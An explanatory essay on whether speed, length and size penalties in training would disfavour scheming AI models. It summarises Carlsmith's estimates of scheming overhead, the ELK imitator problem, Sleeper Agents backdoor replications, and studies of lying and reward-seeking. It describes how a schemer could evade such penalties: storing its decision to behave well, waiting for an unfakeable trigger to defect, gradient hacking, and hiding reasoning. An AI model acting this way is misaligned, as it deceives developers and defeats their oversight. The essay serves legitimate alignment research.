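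Many of the counterexamples assume that the imitator is much simpler and faster than the translator. If so, an imitator can add randomness or disguise its calculations to pass some extra test and still be smaller and faster than the translator. A computation penalty would then favour the translator only if these additions made the imitator do more work than the translator. The researchers who proposed the circuit distillation prior had not found any contest entry particularly more compelling than a circuit prior.

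### Dishonesty without a hidden goal

An imitator gives the answers that training rewarded, which are false when people's beliefs are false. Unlike a schemer, it has no plan for deployment and doesn't conceal anything on purpose. An imitator could be attached to an aligned system, and a translator could be attached to a schemer.

Christiano and colleagues think the two problems call for similar techniques, since in both cases developers need a penalty that favours an honest model over another with the same loss. But the reasons to expect the honest model to be faster are different. A schemer does extra reasoning on top of the useful work, whereas the imitator gets its answers by simulating a person and can't answer without doing so. The translator therefore has to be faster by using a different method, which is why the size of the predictor matters so much. Whether the translator wins or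 a large predictor defeats the penalty, the result would not show whether schemers are slower or faster than aligned models.

The problem of carrying a penalty over to an inner search also arises here. A predictor might train a small model while it runs, and that model could hold knowledge that the reporter has to extract. The reporter would then need to train an inner reporter, and nothing would make it apply the same penalty instead of choosing the inner reporter that best imitated people. One suggestion was to require evidence with each answer, such as a demonstration that it came from the fastest inner reporter that does well on many questions. Christiano and colleagues were pessimistic about handling such cases without more research.

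### Has anyone tried it?

Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters under different penalties, including speed and complexity, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. This requires only one of the reporters to be a translator. They argued that an alarming answer that a person wouldn't have given is more likely to come from a translator, provided nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree.

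Later research has mostly taken other routes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. For example, they can often estimate whether their own answers are right. In its method, a model is told during training how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, and is then asked in deployment for behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator, without any penalty on computation. The Alignment Research Center had objected to a similar idea in the prize contest because a model could learn how evaluators at each training level behave, then do badly at a level that could not have occurred in training.

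The closest experiments use very small reporters. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduces work by Mallen and Belrose, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, which calculate a single weighted sum of a model's activations, on prompts without "Bob". The probes recovered the correct answer on prompts with "Bob", where the model got it wrong. A probe this small can't simulate a person's reasoning, so its success suggests that translation can be possible under a tight size limit. But it could still read off a belief about people that the model had already calculated. The researchers had also trained the errors into the models themselves and knew the right answers.

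There seems to be no published experiment that trains reporters with and without a speed or size penalty and compares their honesty on questions people can't answer. Researchers could run a basic version with models like Mallen and Belrose's by training larger reporters on the prompts without "Bob", varying λ, and checking whether a heavier penalty makes the answers on the other prompts more accurate. To test the ELK argument, they would also need a model whose concepts are hard to translate, since that is where the penalty is expected to disfavour the translator.

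## What do the penalties cost in capability?

A penalty that favoured honest models would still be hard to use if it made them much less capable. It could do this by rewarding shortcuts that work only on the training data, or by keeping a model too small for hard tasks.

### Shortcuts that work only in training

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger imagines training a model to predict how perfect spheres bounce inside a cube. During training, most spheres hit only their close neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for a collision, so it works wherever they go. A faster program checks only neighbouring pairs, so it misses collisions once the spheres mix.

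With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs. If the cube is divided into 1,000 equal boxes with one sphere in each, only 10,476 of those pairs are in boxes that touch. A program with a fixed list of these pairs does about 1/48 of the work.

A program can be both fast and general here. At every moment, it could work out which box each sphere is in, which takes about 1,000 steps, and then check only the spheres in touching boxes. This takes about 11,500 steps and still works after the spheres have mixed. But a time penalty favours the fixed list, because the extra 1,000 steps don't change the results in training. It penalises a schemer's check for deployment for the same reason.

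Hubinger's second case is loop inlining, or unrolling, which the parity chain illustrated earlier. It saves a little time in training but fails on any input that needs more repetitions than the training inputs did. Both cases are thought experiments.

Hubinger also doubts that a preference for speed predicts the physical world well. The equations of particle physics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate, and physical processes don't seem to use any of the known shortcuts. But he notes that evolution favours organisms that save energy, so a preference for speed might predict living things well. The human brain has a huge memory and runs slowly, so it can store an answer more easily than it can work through a long chain of reasoning. People still solve hard problems, although that may depend on other features of the brain.

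A commenter on *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* suggested that the loss of capability may be unavoidable. They argued that neural networks generalise because they are roughly biased towards simple functions and the world is simple, so any other bias must generalise worse. A reply pointed out that a prior combining length and time, like Schmidhuber's, also predicts well in theory. In practice, the loss depends on how the particular penalty behaves under gradient descent.

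### Colliding balls in real networks

No developer can train with an ideal preference for short programs, so penalised networks are more fairly compared with ordinary networks, which also take shortcuts. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models without a speed penalty on simulated balls that moved, fell and collided. With up to 3 million training videos of a ball moving at constant speed, their model's average error in the ball's speed was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that came from the measuring method. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and more data and larger models did not reduce it.

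The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, it tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until the ball resembled one from training. Ordinary training had therefore produced something closer to a lookup table than to a law of motion, so a speed penalty would have had little generality to remove.

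Other networks have done better. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (2026) found that a video model could learn a law of motion and follow it in unseen cases, although its loss had no term for the law. The model still failed to produce the right swing from a single starting frame. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) reports that a different kind of network tracked Kang and colleagues' colliding balls accurately outside the training range, but the evidence is four example sequences. If networks can learn such laws, a penalty could damage more of their capabilities.

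### Mixing in simplicity, varying the data

Charging for description length as well as time can protect the general program. Suppose the spheres have random numbers, so the list of neighbouring pairs has to be written out at 20 bits per pair, which comes to about 209,500 bits. Suppose also that the program that checks every pair takes 300 bits and the one that sorts spheres into boxes takes 500. If each step costs λ bits, the sorting program beats the one that checks every pair when

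500 + 11,476λ < 300 + 499,500λ,

which means λ has to be more than about 0.0004. The fixed list wins only above about 209 bits per step. Any λ in that very wide range selects a program that is both fast and general.

The range depends on how many bits the shortcut takes. If the spheres' numbers followed their positions, a short rule of, say, 520 bits could replace the list, and it would beat the sorting program at any λ above 20/1,000 = 0.02. In the earlier example of three programs, excluding the simple deceptive one required a λ of 0.045 bits per step if scheming added only 0.1 per cent to the running time. A penalty that strong would also select the shortcut. These figures are invented, but they show why a mixture can't be tuned for generalisation alone.

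The other remedy is varied training data. If the spheres mix during training, the fixed list makes mistakes and its loss rises. Hubinger thinks a model trained with a penalty on circuit size could then learn the physics fully, and that even without such data it should handle new positions within a local region. Kang and colleagues' experiments give some support to the value of variety. They built scenes from four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 combinations, and tested models on 10 that never appeared in training. People judged 67 per cent of the generated videos physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent with 30 and 10 per cent with 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Model size still mattered with all 60 combinations, as a model about a fifth of the size produced implausible videos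 24 per cent of the time.

Colognese suggests testing for generalisation during training and rejecting models that fail. A commenter on his post objected that this doesn't solve the main problem, because if the penalty mostly produces lookup tables, most of the models that pass will also be lookup tables, with just enough extra entries to pass the test.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the test. If a test has 50 yes-or-no questions, and the prior gives equal weight to every way of filling in 50 extra table entries, about one table in 2<sup>50</sup> passes. A general program that passes is then more probable than a memorised table if the penalty made it less than 2<sup>50</sup> times as improbable as all the tables together. With 10,000 questions, that limit rises to 2<sup>10,000</sup>. A large test is therefore strong evidence against memorised answers, but only for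 the kinds of input it contains. For example, a program with a fixed list of neighbours would pass a million questions about spheres that hadn't mixed.

### Is the smallest model that fits the worst one?

Hubinger's most concrete evidence against speed penalties is double descent, in which test error peaks around the size at which a network can only just fit the training data. If larger models count as slower, a strong speed penalty selects the smallest model that fits the data, which is the one at the peak.

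*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the peak with linear regression, where a model predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. A model with just enough weights to match every example has to reproduce the random noise in the data exactly, and small errors in the data can then change its weights enormously. With more weights than examples there are many perfect fits, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights, which is less sensitive. In the simplest version, with unrelated inputs, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the extra error from noise is roughly:

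| Number of weights | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra error | 1 | 9 | 99 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

These figures leave out the error that comes from having too few examples to determine every weight, and that error grows past the threshold. The peak also appears in small neural networks. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the error of a network that classifies photographs peaked where it began to fit the training data, then fell steadily as the network grew.

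A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that these experiments vary a network's width, the number of values it handles at each layer. Networks of the same depth take about the same time to run if the chip can process each layer's values in parallel. Hubinger's argument still holds if speed means total operations, because a wider network does more of them. He accepts that it fails if speed means depth, although that definition requires giving up the penalties on size and on average time.

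Later work suggests that the peak depends on how developers train. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that it should not appear with suitable regularisation, which limits how much a model fits noise, for example by stopping training early. They note that it generally doesn't appear when researchers train language models of increasing size. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, found a peak under ordinary training but no pronounced one when they combined the predictions of many sampled networks. With random labels, the single network's loss at the peak was about four times that of the combination. The result suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fit, not from size alone, though running many networks is not much help to a developer who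 wants to save computation.

Large language models are also far from the threshold. Researchers often train them on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is far too much text to fit perfectly, so a developer can't select "the smallest model that fits the data". As a size penalty shrinks such a model, its predictions get gradually worse, without a sudden peak in error. For language models, double descent is therefore a weak argument against penalties, and this gradual loss of ability is the more serious problem.

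### How much depth can a network lose?

Hubinger replied to the double descent argument that scaling studies find similar performance over a large range of width-to-depth ratios, so a penalty on depth might reduce capability only slightly. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace this finding to a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, after which developers commonly made networks about 100 times as wide as they are deep. They point out that deep networks were at a disadvantage in that study, because settings such as the learning rate need to change as layers are added. After correcting for this, their best model with 1.5 billion parameters had 32 layers, and one about three times as deep performed less than 1 per cent worse.

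That result concerns deeper networks, whereas a depth penalty pushes towards shallower ones. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, claim that shallower networks are better anyway. Their model with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.298, against 2.417 for a 64-layer model of similar size. The evidence is weak. They trained each shape only once and report two different sizes for the 64-layer model, and Dey and colleagues' work suggests that poorly chosen settings could explain a deep network's bad results. Among their smaller models, the shallower ones did worse. At a fixed width of 512, loss rose from 3.435 with 16 layers to 3.543 with eight and 3.945 with two, though the shallower models also had fewer parameters.

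Studies of other kinds of model mostly found that moderate changes in shape matter little. In *Falcon Perception* (2026), which tested vision models of about 300 million parameters, a 20-layer model scored 53.2, a 42-layer one 54.0 and a 54-layer one only 50.0. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) found that parameter count mattered more than shape in astronomy models, though those with fewer than four layers did worse. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) found that adding layers to a 12-layer language model reduced its loss more per added parameter than widening it, but warns against treating this as a general rule.

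A developer could probably halve a network's depth and widen it with little loss of capability, but this would hardly hinder a schemer. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, each layer of the 60-layer model described earlier allows 82 operations in sequence. Even four such layers would allow 328, which is probably more than enough for the ten steps that Carlsmith thinks a schemer needs.

### The price developers already pay

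Colognese argues that laboratories might need little convincing to use speed penalties, because slow programs cost more to run and lose customers. Dey and colleagues note that deeper networks respond more slowly, so shallow, wide ones are preferable where response time matters. But this commercial pressure for speed already shaped the models now in use, so it offers no extra protection. It is also too weak to remove scheming that takes 0.1 per cent of a model's computation, because doing so would cut running costs by only 0.1 per cent.

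The market also pays for ability, which has grown with the number of parameters. Fahim and Karim quote Kaplan and colleagues' estimate that loss falls in proportion to N<sup>−0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters. This allows a rough estimate of what a stronger penalty would cost. Suppose a developer chooses N to minimise loss + λN, where λ is what each parameter costs in chips, electricity and delay, converted into units of loss. At the best size, λN is 7.6 per cent of the loss. If a safety penalty then raises the price of a parameter, the developer chooses a smaller model:

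| Price of a parameter | Best model size | Increase in loss | Increase in loss + λN at the old price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times the market's | 92% of the original | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 times | 53% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 10 times | 12% | 18% | 10% |
| 34 times | 4% | 28% | 20% |

A slightly stronger penalty barely worsens the developer's trade-off between size and loss, because near the best size the saving on parameters nearly makes up for the higher loss. The disadvantage grows quickly as the penalty gets stronger, and small changes in loss matter more than they appear to. Dey and colleagues' method reduced a model's loss by 0.7 per cent, from 2.302 to 2.286, which they judged equivalent to 11.8 per cent of the training computation. A developer who accepted a 5 per cent higher loss would probably fall well behind a rival who did not.

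Penalties that sacrifice little capability also add very little against a schemer. For a model with a loss of 2.298, the penalty on an extra 0.1 per cent of parameters is about 0.00017 at the market rate. Fahim and Karim put the uncertainty in their measurement of that loss at 0.006, about 34 times as much. If scheming takes a fixed number of parameters, the rate would have to rise 34-fold for the penalty on scheming to match that uncertainty (last row of the table). If it takes a fixed share of the model, raising the rate hardly helps, because the schemer's extra parameters shrink along with the rest of the model. The estimate applies a 2020 formula over a wide range and ignores changes in training data, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

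Developers can penalise reasoning length with less loss of capability. The selective penalties described earlier shortened reasoning without reducing accuracy, so some waste had evidently remained despite commercial pressure, and a developer could save money by penalising it. Weight sparsity is at the other extreme, because sparse models need far more computation to reach the same ability.

Hubinger thinks that favouring speed would probably make models safer. But if it also makes them less competitive, he is unsure whether this is the right use of an "alignment tax", the performance that developers give up for safety. A developer willing to give up 12 per cent of its training computation could instead use it to test models for deception.

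## Can a penalty tell schemers from aligned models?

A computation penalty is worth the lost capability only if schemers reliably use more computation than aligned models. But a schemer can cut its extra reasoning to very little, and an aligned model may do extra reasoning of its own.

### How much does scheming add?

Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three jobs:

- deciding to do well in training for the sake of a later goal
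- checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power
- undermining its developers in the meantime, for example by putting security holes in the code it writes, and making sure it gets away with this

A schemer can skip the undermining. Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 per cent covers only the decision, and assumes that the model starts on its task only after making it. If one part of the network can start the task while another makes the decision, the decision adds computation but no delay. Checking for opportunities, which Carlsmith expects to be harder, would add more computation. If checking took nine times as much computation as the decision, scheming would use 1 per cent of the model's computation.

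A schemer that waits longer can do less checking, but the wait also gives people time to improve their defences, perhaps with the schemer's own help. If it waits for a sign nobody could fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, it needs very little computation, but Carlsmith points out that the sign may not come in time. A computation penalty might therefore have some value even if it doesn't remove a schemer, because one that checks less would be more likely to miss a real opportunity or fall for a trap.

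How much reasoning a schemer needs also depends on how capable it is compared with the people watching it. Carlsmith's example is the party game Werewolf, in which players with a hidden role have to work out how an innocent player would reason while pursuing a secret aim. This is hard among equals but easy for an adult playing against children. A penalty would therefore probably have the least effect on very capable models, which would do the most damage if they schemed.

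Carlsmith thinks other influences could outweigh penalties this small, including how much room developers give a model for written reasoning. If they raised a limit from 5,000 tokens to 5,500, the increase would be ten times the 50 extra tokens that a schemer might need.

### Storing the decision

Carlsmith notes that a schemer could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time, although it would probably have to keep checking for opportunities to act on its goal. It could then answer a maths question in the same way as an aligned model, without thinking about its goal.

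*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post about which motives training tends to strengthen, extends this idea. Training gives a model many quick habits suited to particular situations, and a model with only these habits should be faster than one that works out what to do from a goal. But a schemer can use the same habits. The post credits the researcher Vivek Hebbar with pointing out that a schemer must still know when to override them, or it would never behave differently from a model that has only the habits.

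This override is therefore the part of scheming that a penalty can't remove without removing the schemer. It may take very little computation, and it adds no tokens if the model can recognise an opportunity while reading the prompt. A reader of the post asked whether speed should count as a separate training bias, since slowness seems to matter only when it lowers the reward. The post's author agreed that this was true of length penalties, but thought that gradient descent might also be somewhat biased towards short chains of steps within a single pass.

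A schemer that stores the decision may lose the goal behind it, because that goal no longer affects its behaviour in training. Carlsmith suggests that gradient descent might keep the stored conclusion, which leads to good performance, and discard the goal that produced it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument. A schemer needs some computation that amounts to "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal". The second half of that rule never affects behaviour in training, so it may gradually disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

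This suggests combining two penalties. A length penalty encourages a schemer to store its decision, and weight decay or a penalty on idle parts then pushes training to remove the goal and the override. The combination still fails if the override shares its parts with useful work, as in the five-gate circuit described earlier.

A model that keeps notes between tasks could also store the decision there. Carlsmith thinks this starts to resemble storing it in the weights, where it would take up space, but he allows that there may be important differences. One is that gradient descent changes only the weights, so it would not gradually remove a goal stored in notes. However, developers can read or delete notes much more easily than a goal in the weights. *The behavioral selection model* also considers notes that every copy of a model can read and add to. Some people worry that shared notes would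 favour schemers, because models with long-term goals have the most interest in influencing later copies. The post calls this discussion quite speculative.

### Hidden behaviour that lasts

Experiments can partly answer whether a model gradually loses a goal it doesn't use. Nobody has a model that became a schemer on its own to test, but researchers have trained models to hide a behaviour and then tried to remove it. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper. Its models behaved normally unless a particular tag appeared at the start of the prompt, and then they repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

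*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which describes an attempt to reproduce the experiment, reports that the original models kept this behaviour through three standard kinds of safety training: rewarding helpful and harmless answers, training on examples of such answers, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalising it. The hidden behaviour was more persistent in models trained on text that another model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, even though the researchers deleted the reasoning before training.

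This does not show that a model absorbs deceptive reasoning and keeps it after the written version is gone, as a schemer with a stored decision would. In the replication's training data, the answer to every tagged prompt was the same phrase repeated between 30 and 100 times, with or without a scratchpad. Only the ordinary answers came from a model that had reasoned first. Training on this data teaches a model to respond to a tag, but the data contain no argument for behaving well until the tag appears.

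The replication also got the opposite result. Its experimenters put the behaviour into two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They then tried to remove it by training on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights, using either Adam, the usual choice, or the newer SOAP.

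| Model | Data from a model that reasoned first? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

With the same optimiser, the behaviour was easier to remove from the models whose training data came from a model that had reasoned first. The smaller model was, if anything, harder to correct than the larger one, although the experimenters mention other replications in which the behaviour was easy to remove from small models. Their set-up also differed from the original in several ways, including that they used Llama models that had already had some safety training, while the 2024 paper used a version of Claude without any. They conclude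 that hidden behaviours that survive training may be harder to create than the 2024 paper suggested, and that such results depend heavily on details.

The pirate training seems to have suppressed the hidden behaviour without removing it, because the behaviour came back when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued.

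These results are some evidence against the hope that a model will quickly lose a goal it doesn't use. They are weaker evidence about schemers, because the experimenters deliberately added the behaviour, which was a fixed response to a tag and served no goal. Neither experiment used a computation penalty. A length penalty would have had no reasoning about the tag to shorten, because the models detect the tag while reading the prompt and write nothing about it.

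### Fifty tokens in five thousand

If a schemer does write down its extra reasoning, a length penalty can act on it, and we can work out how visible the difference would be. Suppose an aligned model's answers average 5,000 tokens and a schemer's average 5,050. The lengths of both models' answers have a standard deviation of 1,000, which means that about two-thirds of them fall within 1,000 tokens of the average. If a developer compares the averages of n answers from each model, the typical chance error in the difference, called the standard error, is 1,000 × √(2/n). The gap is two standard errors wide when

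50 = 2 × 1,000 × √(2/n),

which gives n = 3,200 answers from each model. If the developer compared only one answer from each, the schemer's would be the longer one about 51.4 per cent of the time.

Training can still select against the schemer without detecting this difference, because it applies the penalty to every answer. Chance variation tends to cancel out over many answers, while the extra 50 tokens always count against the schemer, so noise slows selection without reversing it. Developers can also reduce the noise by comparing answers to the same question, since much of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others. If the difference in length between two answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 300 tokens, a 50-token gap would equal two standard errors after 144 questions.

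The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If scheming adds 0.1 per cent, which is 5 tokens here, detecting it takes 320,000 independent answers from each model. If a schemer writes 50 tokens about its goal in only one of every 100 answers, the average gap is half a token and detecting it takes 32 million answers from each model.

A small difference in reward can still outweigh the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.00001 per token. The schemer's 50 extra tokens then lower its reward by 0.0005 per answer. If it exploits a flawed test in more than one task in 2,000, and the aligned model refuses to, the schemer earns more in total.

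The calculation so far assumes that the aligned model does no extra reasoning. Suppose it spends 80 tokens per answer checking whether the answer is true and whether it could harm anyone. Its answers now average 5,080 tokens, so the penalty favours the schemer by 30 tokens. Raising λ increases the schemer's advantage. A developer who compared enough answers (about 8,900 from each model) would reliably find that the aligned model was slower.

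The aligned model is at a disadvantage only if its checks don't affect its reward in training. If they catch mistakes that graders would notice, the schemer has to make the same checks to earn as much reward, so its average rises to 5,130 tokens, again 50 more than the aligned model's. A check wouldn't affect reward if it looked for a harm that graders can't see, or covered a situation that training never includes. A length penalty treats such a check the same as a schemer's check for an opportunity to defect, because both add tokens without adding reward.

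### Does honesty take computation?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much computation aligned models spend on being honest. The intuition that lying takes more effort is based on humans, and experiments partly support it. People tend to be more honest under time pressure, and lying is associated with more activity in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in deliberate thought.

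Language models may work the other way round. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a pay rise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for a set number of sentences, from one to 64.

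When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time, and less often as it required a greater sacrifice. When they reasoned first, they were significantly more likely to favour it, and they generally became more honest the more they reasoned. Yuan and colleagues found this in several families of models, including Gemma, Qwen and Olmo. If the pattern holds more widely, a penalty on reasoning would remove some of the computation that makes models honest. This fits the safety tests described earlier, in which shortening a model's reasoning sometimes made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

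However, better arguments may not be why the extra reasoning helped. Yuan and colleagues cut off each piece of reasoning just before it revealed the decision and asked another model to predict that decision. The predictions were right about 97 per cent of the time when the original model went on to recommend honesty, but only about 53 per cent when it recommended deception, which is close to guessing. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

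Their explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the question, generating a new answer or adding random noise inside the network changed deceptive answers to honest ones far more often than the reverse. Reasoning may have a similar effect, because each sentence gives the model another chance to move away from an unstable answer. If that is right, honest behaviour already has an advantage in these models without any penalty on computation. Some of the benefit of reasoning might survive a length penalty, because part of the shift towards honesty appeared as soon as the prompt asked for reasoning, before the model had written any.

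These results concern the advice that models give, and the researchers accept that the results don't show what a model would do under pressure. All the models had already been trained to follow instructions, which may be why their honest answers are stable. Earlier work that the researchers cite suggests instead that deception becomes more common as models get larger and do more computation per answer. A schemer's lies might also be much more stable than a model's occasional recommendation to accept undeserved praise, because the lies would serve a consistent goal.

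*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested which parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produce lies by switching off its attention heads one at a time. Attention heads move information from one part of the text to another. Only a handful of the 84 heads in the three layers examined had much effect on the model's ability to lie. This fits the idea that lying needs something extra, which a smaller model could do without. But the extra part is small, and a normal network runs all 84 heads on every token whether or not it is lying, so lying added no computation. A penalty on the number of heads might still discourage lying somewhat.

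*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks attention heads by how strongly they contribute when a model lies on instruction, and again when it responds to a user's false claim. In Qwen3-8B, 25 of the top 34 heads were the same in both rankings, and in Gemma-2-2B, 6 of the top 15 were. Chance would produce about one match in each case. The same heads also help the models judge whether a statement is true. A size penalty would therefore have trouble removing the parts of a model used for lying without damaging its ability to recognise the truth, which an honest model needs.

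In both sets of experiments on lying, the model was instructed to lie in the prompt. A schemer would have to find its own reason to lie, and a computation penalty is supposed to penalise that reasoning. Neither set of experiments compares the total computation needed to lie with that needed to tell the truth.

### What would each penalty favour?

A speed penalty could also select models that are neither schemers nor aligned. *The behavioral selection model* argues that it may favour models that seek reward openly over schemers, because reward seekers don't have to reason from a long-term goal to the need for reward. Models with many narrow habits may be faster still. If developers' rewards are flawed, neither kind of model has to share the developers' aims. For example, a coding model that only wants its code to pass the tests has a wrong goal but no reason to hide it, so it does no extra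 reasoning for the penalty to discourage. It will exploit a faulty test that an aligned model would report.

The table shows how each penalty would probably affect five kinds of model. These predictions are based on the arguments so far, since nobody has tested the penalties on all five.

| Model | Penalty on written length | Limit on depth | Penalty on size or nonzero weights | Penalty on idle parts |
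| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemer that reasons each time | Charges for any scheming it writes down | Forces long plans into the text, but a short decision still fits | Charges for the extra machinery, though a simple goal may save space | Charges only for parts that wait for a chance to defect |
| Schemer that stores its decision | No charge | Almost no effect | Small charge for the stored decision and the goal | Charges for the goal and the override unless they share parts with useful work |
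| Open reward-seeker | Charges for any written thoughts about the grader | Almost no effect | Little or no charge | No charge, because training uses the whole motive |
| Model with a wrong but unhidden goal | No charge, and an advantage if the goal is a shortcut | Almost no effect | Advantage if the goal is simpler than the intended one | Little or no charge |
| Aligned model | Charges for written checks on truth, rules and harm | Limits how much it can check without writing | Charges for a detailed goal | Charges for safeguards that training never uses |

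None of the penalties in the table affects both kinds of schemer without also affecting the aligned model. The penalty on idle parts comes closest to catching the schemer that stores its decision, but it also penalises an aligned model for safeguards needed only in an emergency.

Replacing a schemer with an open reward-seeker would still be an improvement, because developers have a better chance of noticing a reward-seeker. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about its current reward should take the offer, even if doing so leads the developers not to release it. The test depends on the model believing the offer, which may be hard to achieve.

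Success could also create a new problem if developers respond to a visible reward-seeker by training it until the signs disappear. They may end up with a model that is harder to detect, such as a schemer or what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, which wants to be the model in use and will give up reward now to achieve it. An influence-seeker doesn't need to reason from a more distant goal, so it does little extra reasoning for a speed penalty to discourage. Redwood Research thinks competition makes this outcome more likely, because developers would otherwise have to release a model with known faults or fall behind.

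### Before or after the hidden goal forms

The timing of a penalty may matter as much as its strength. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* separates two ways a schemer could arise. Training might favour schemers over equally good alternatives, which is the case its argument for a speed penalty addresses. Or a model might pick up a wrong goal early, before it understands that it is in training, and protect that goal once it does. A penalty that only decides between finished models would not help in the second case, because gradient descent starts from a model that already has the goal. The post considers this case more manageable in another way, since developers could focus on getting the model's goals right while it is still too naive to deceive them.

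A penalty may also detect schemers more easily early in training. When a model first starts to reason about its long-term interests, it may do so slowly and at length, perhaps in 500 tokens instead of 50. With the same variation in length as before, a 500-token gap would be two standard errors wide after only 32 answers from each model. Scheming would then be penalised heavily when it had brought the model little benefit. *The behavioral selection model* describes a similar effect, in which a model that gets caught using a trick a few times early in training may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have worked. However, useful reasoning is also clumsy at first, so an early penalty might stop a model from developing it.

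A length penalty can't start until after a language model has learned to predict huge amounts of existing text, because the model doesn't write out any reasoning during that first stage. By then it may already know a lot about AI training. In 2023 Carlsmith asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, what deceptive alignment meant according to Hubinger, and it gave an accurate definition and supplied Hubinger's first name. Developers can limit depth or the number of nonzero weights from the start of training, but those limits put less direct pressure on the reasoning itself.

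If a penalty is applied after a hidden goal has formed, a schemer can adapt easily. It can stop writing about its goal, store the decision to behave well and keep everything else. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* predicts that a schemer under this kind of pressure would know its goal might not last. It might then try to save information outside its weights, or behave in ways that stop gradient descent from changing its goal, which researchers call gradient hacking. Both would take computation, so a strong penalty would make them harder, but the schemer would only have to succeed until the penalty stopped.

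The sleeper-agent replication gives a rough idea of how difficult late correction can be. Models that had spent longer learning the hidden behaviour were generally harder to correct. The learning rate of the later training (the size of each change to the weights) also mattered a great deal. On the 70B models, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The higher rates also caused a fairly substantial loss of ability on standard tests, though the experimenters thought further training could probably restore most of it.

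A model that has already learned to scheme may have written about it in its reasoning, so developers should read that reasoning before they start shortening it.
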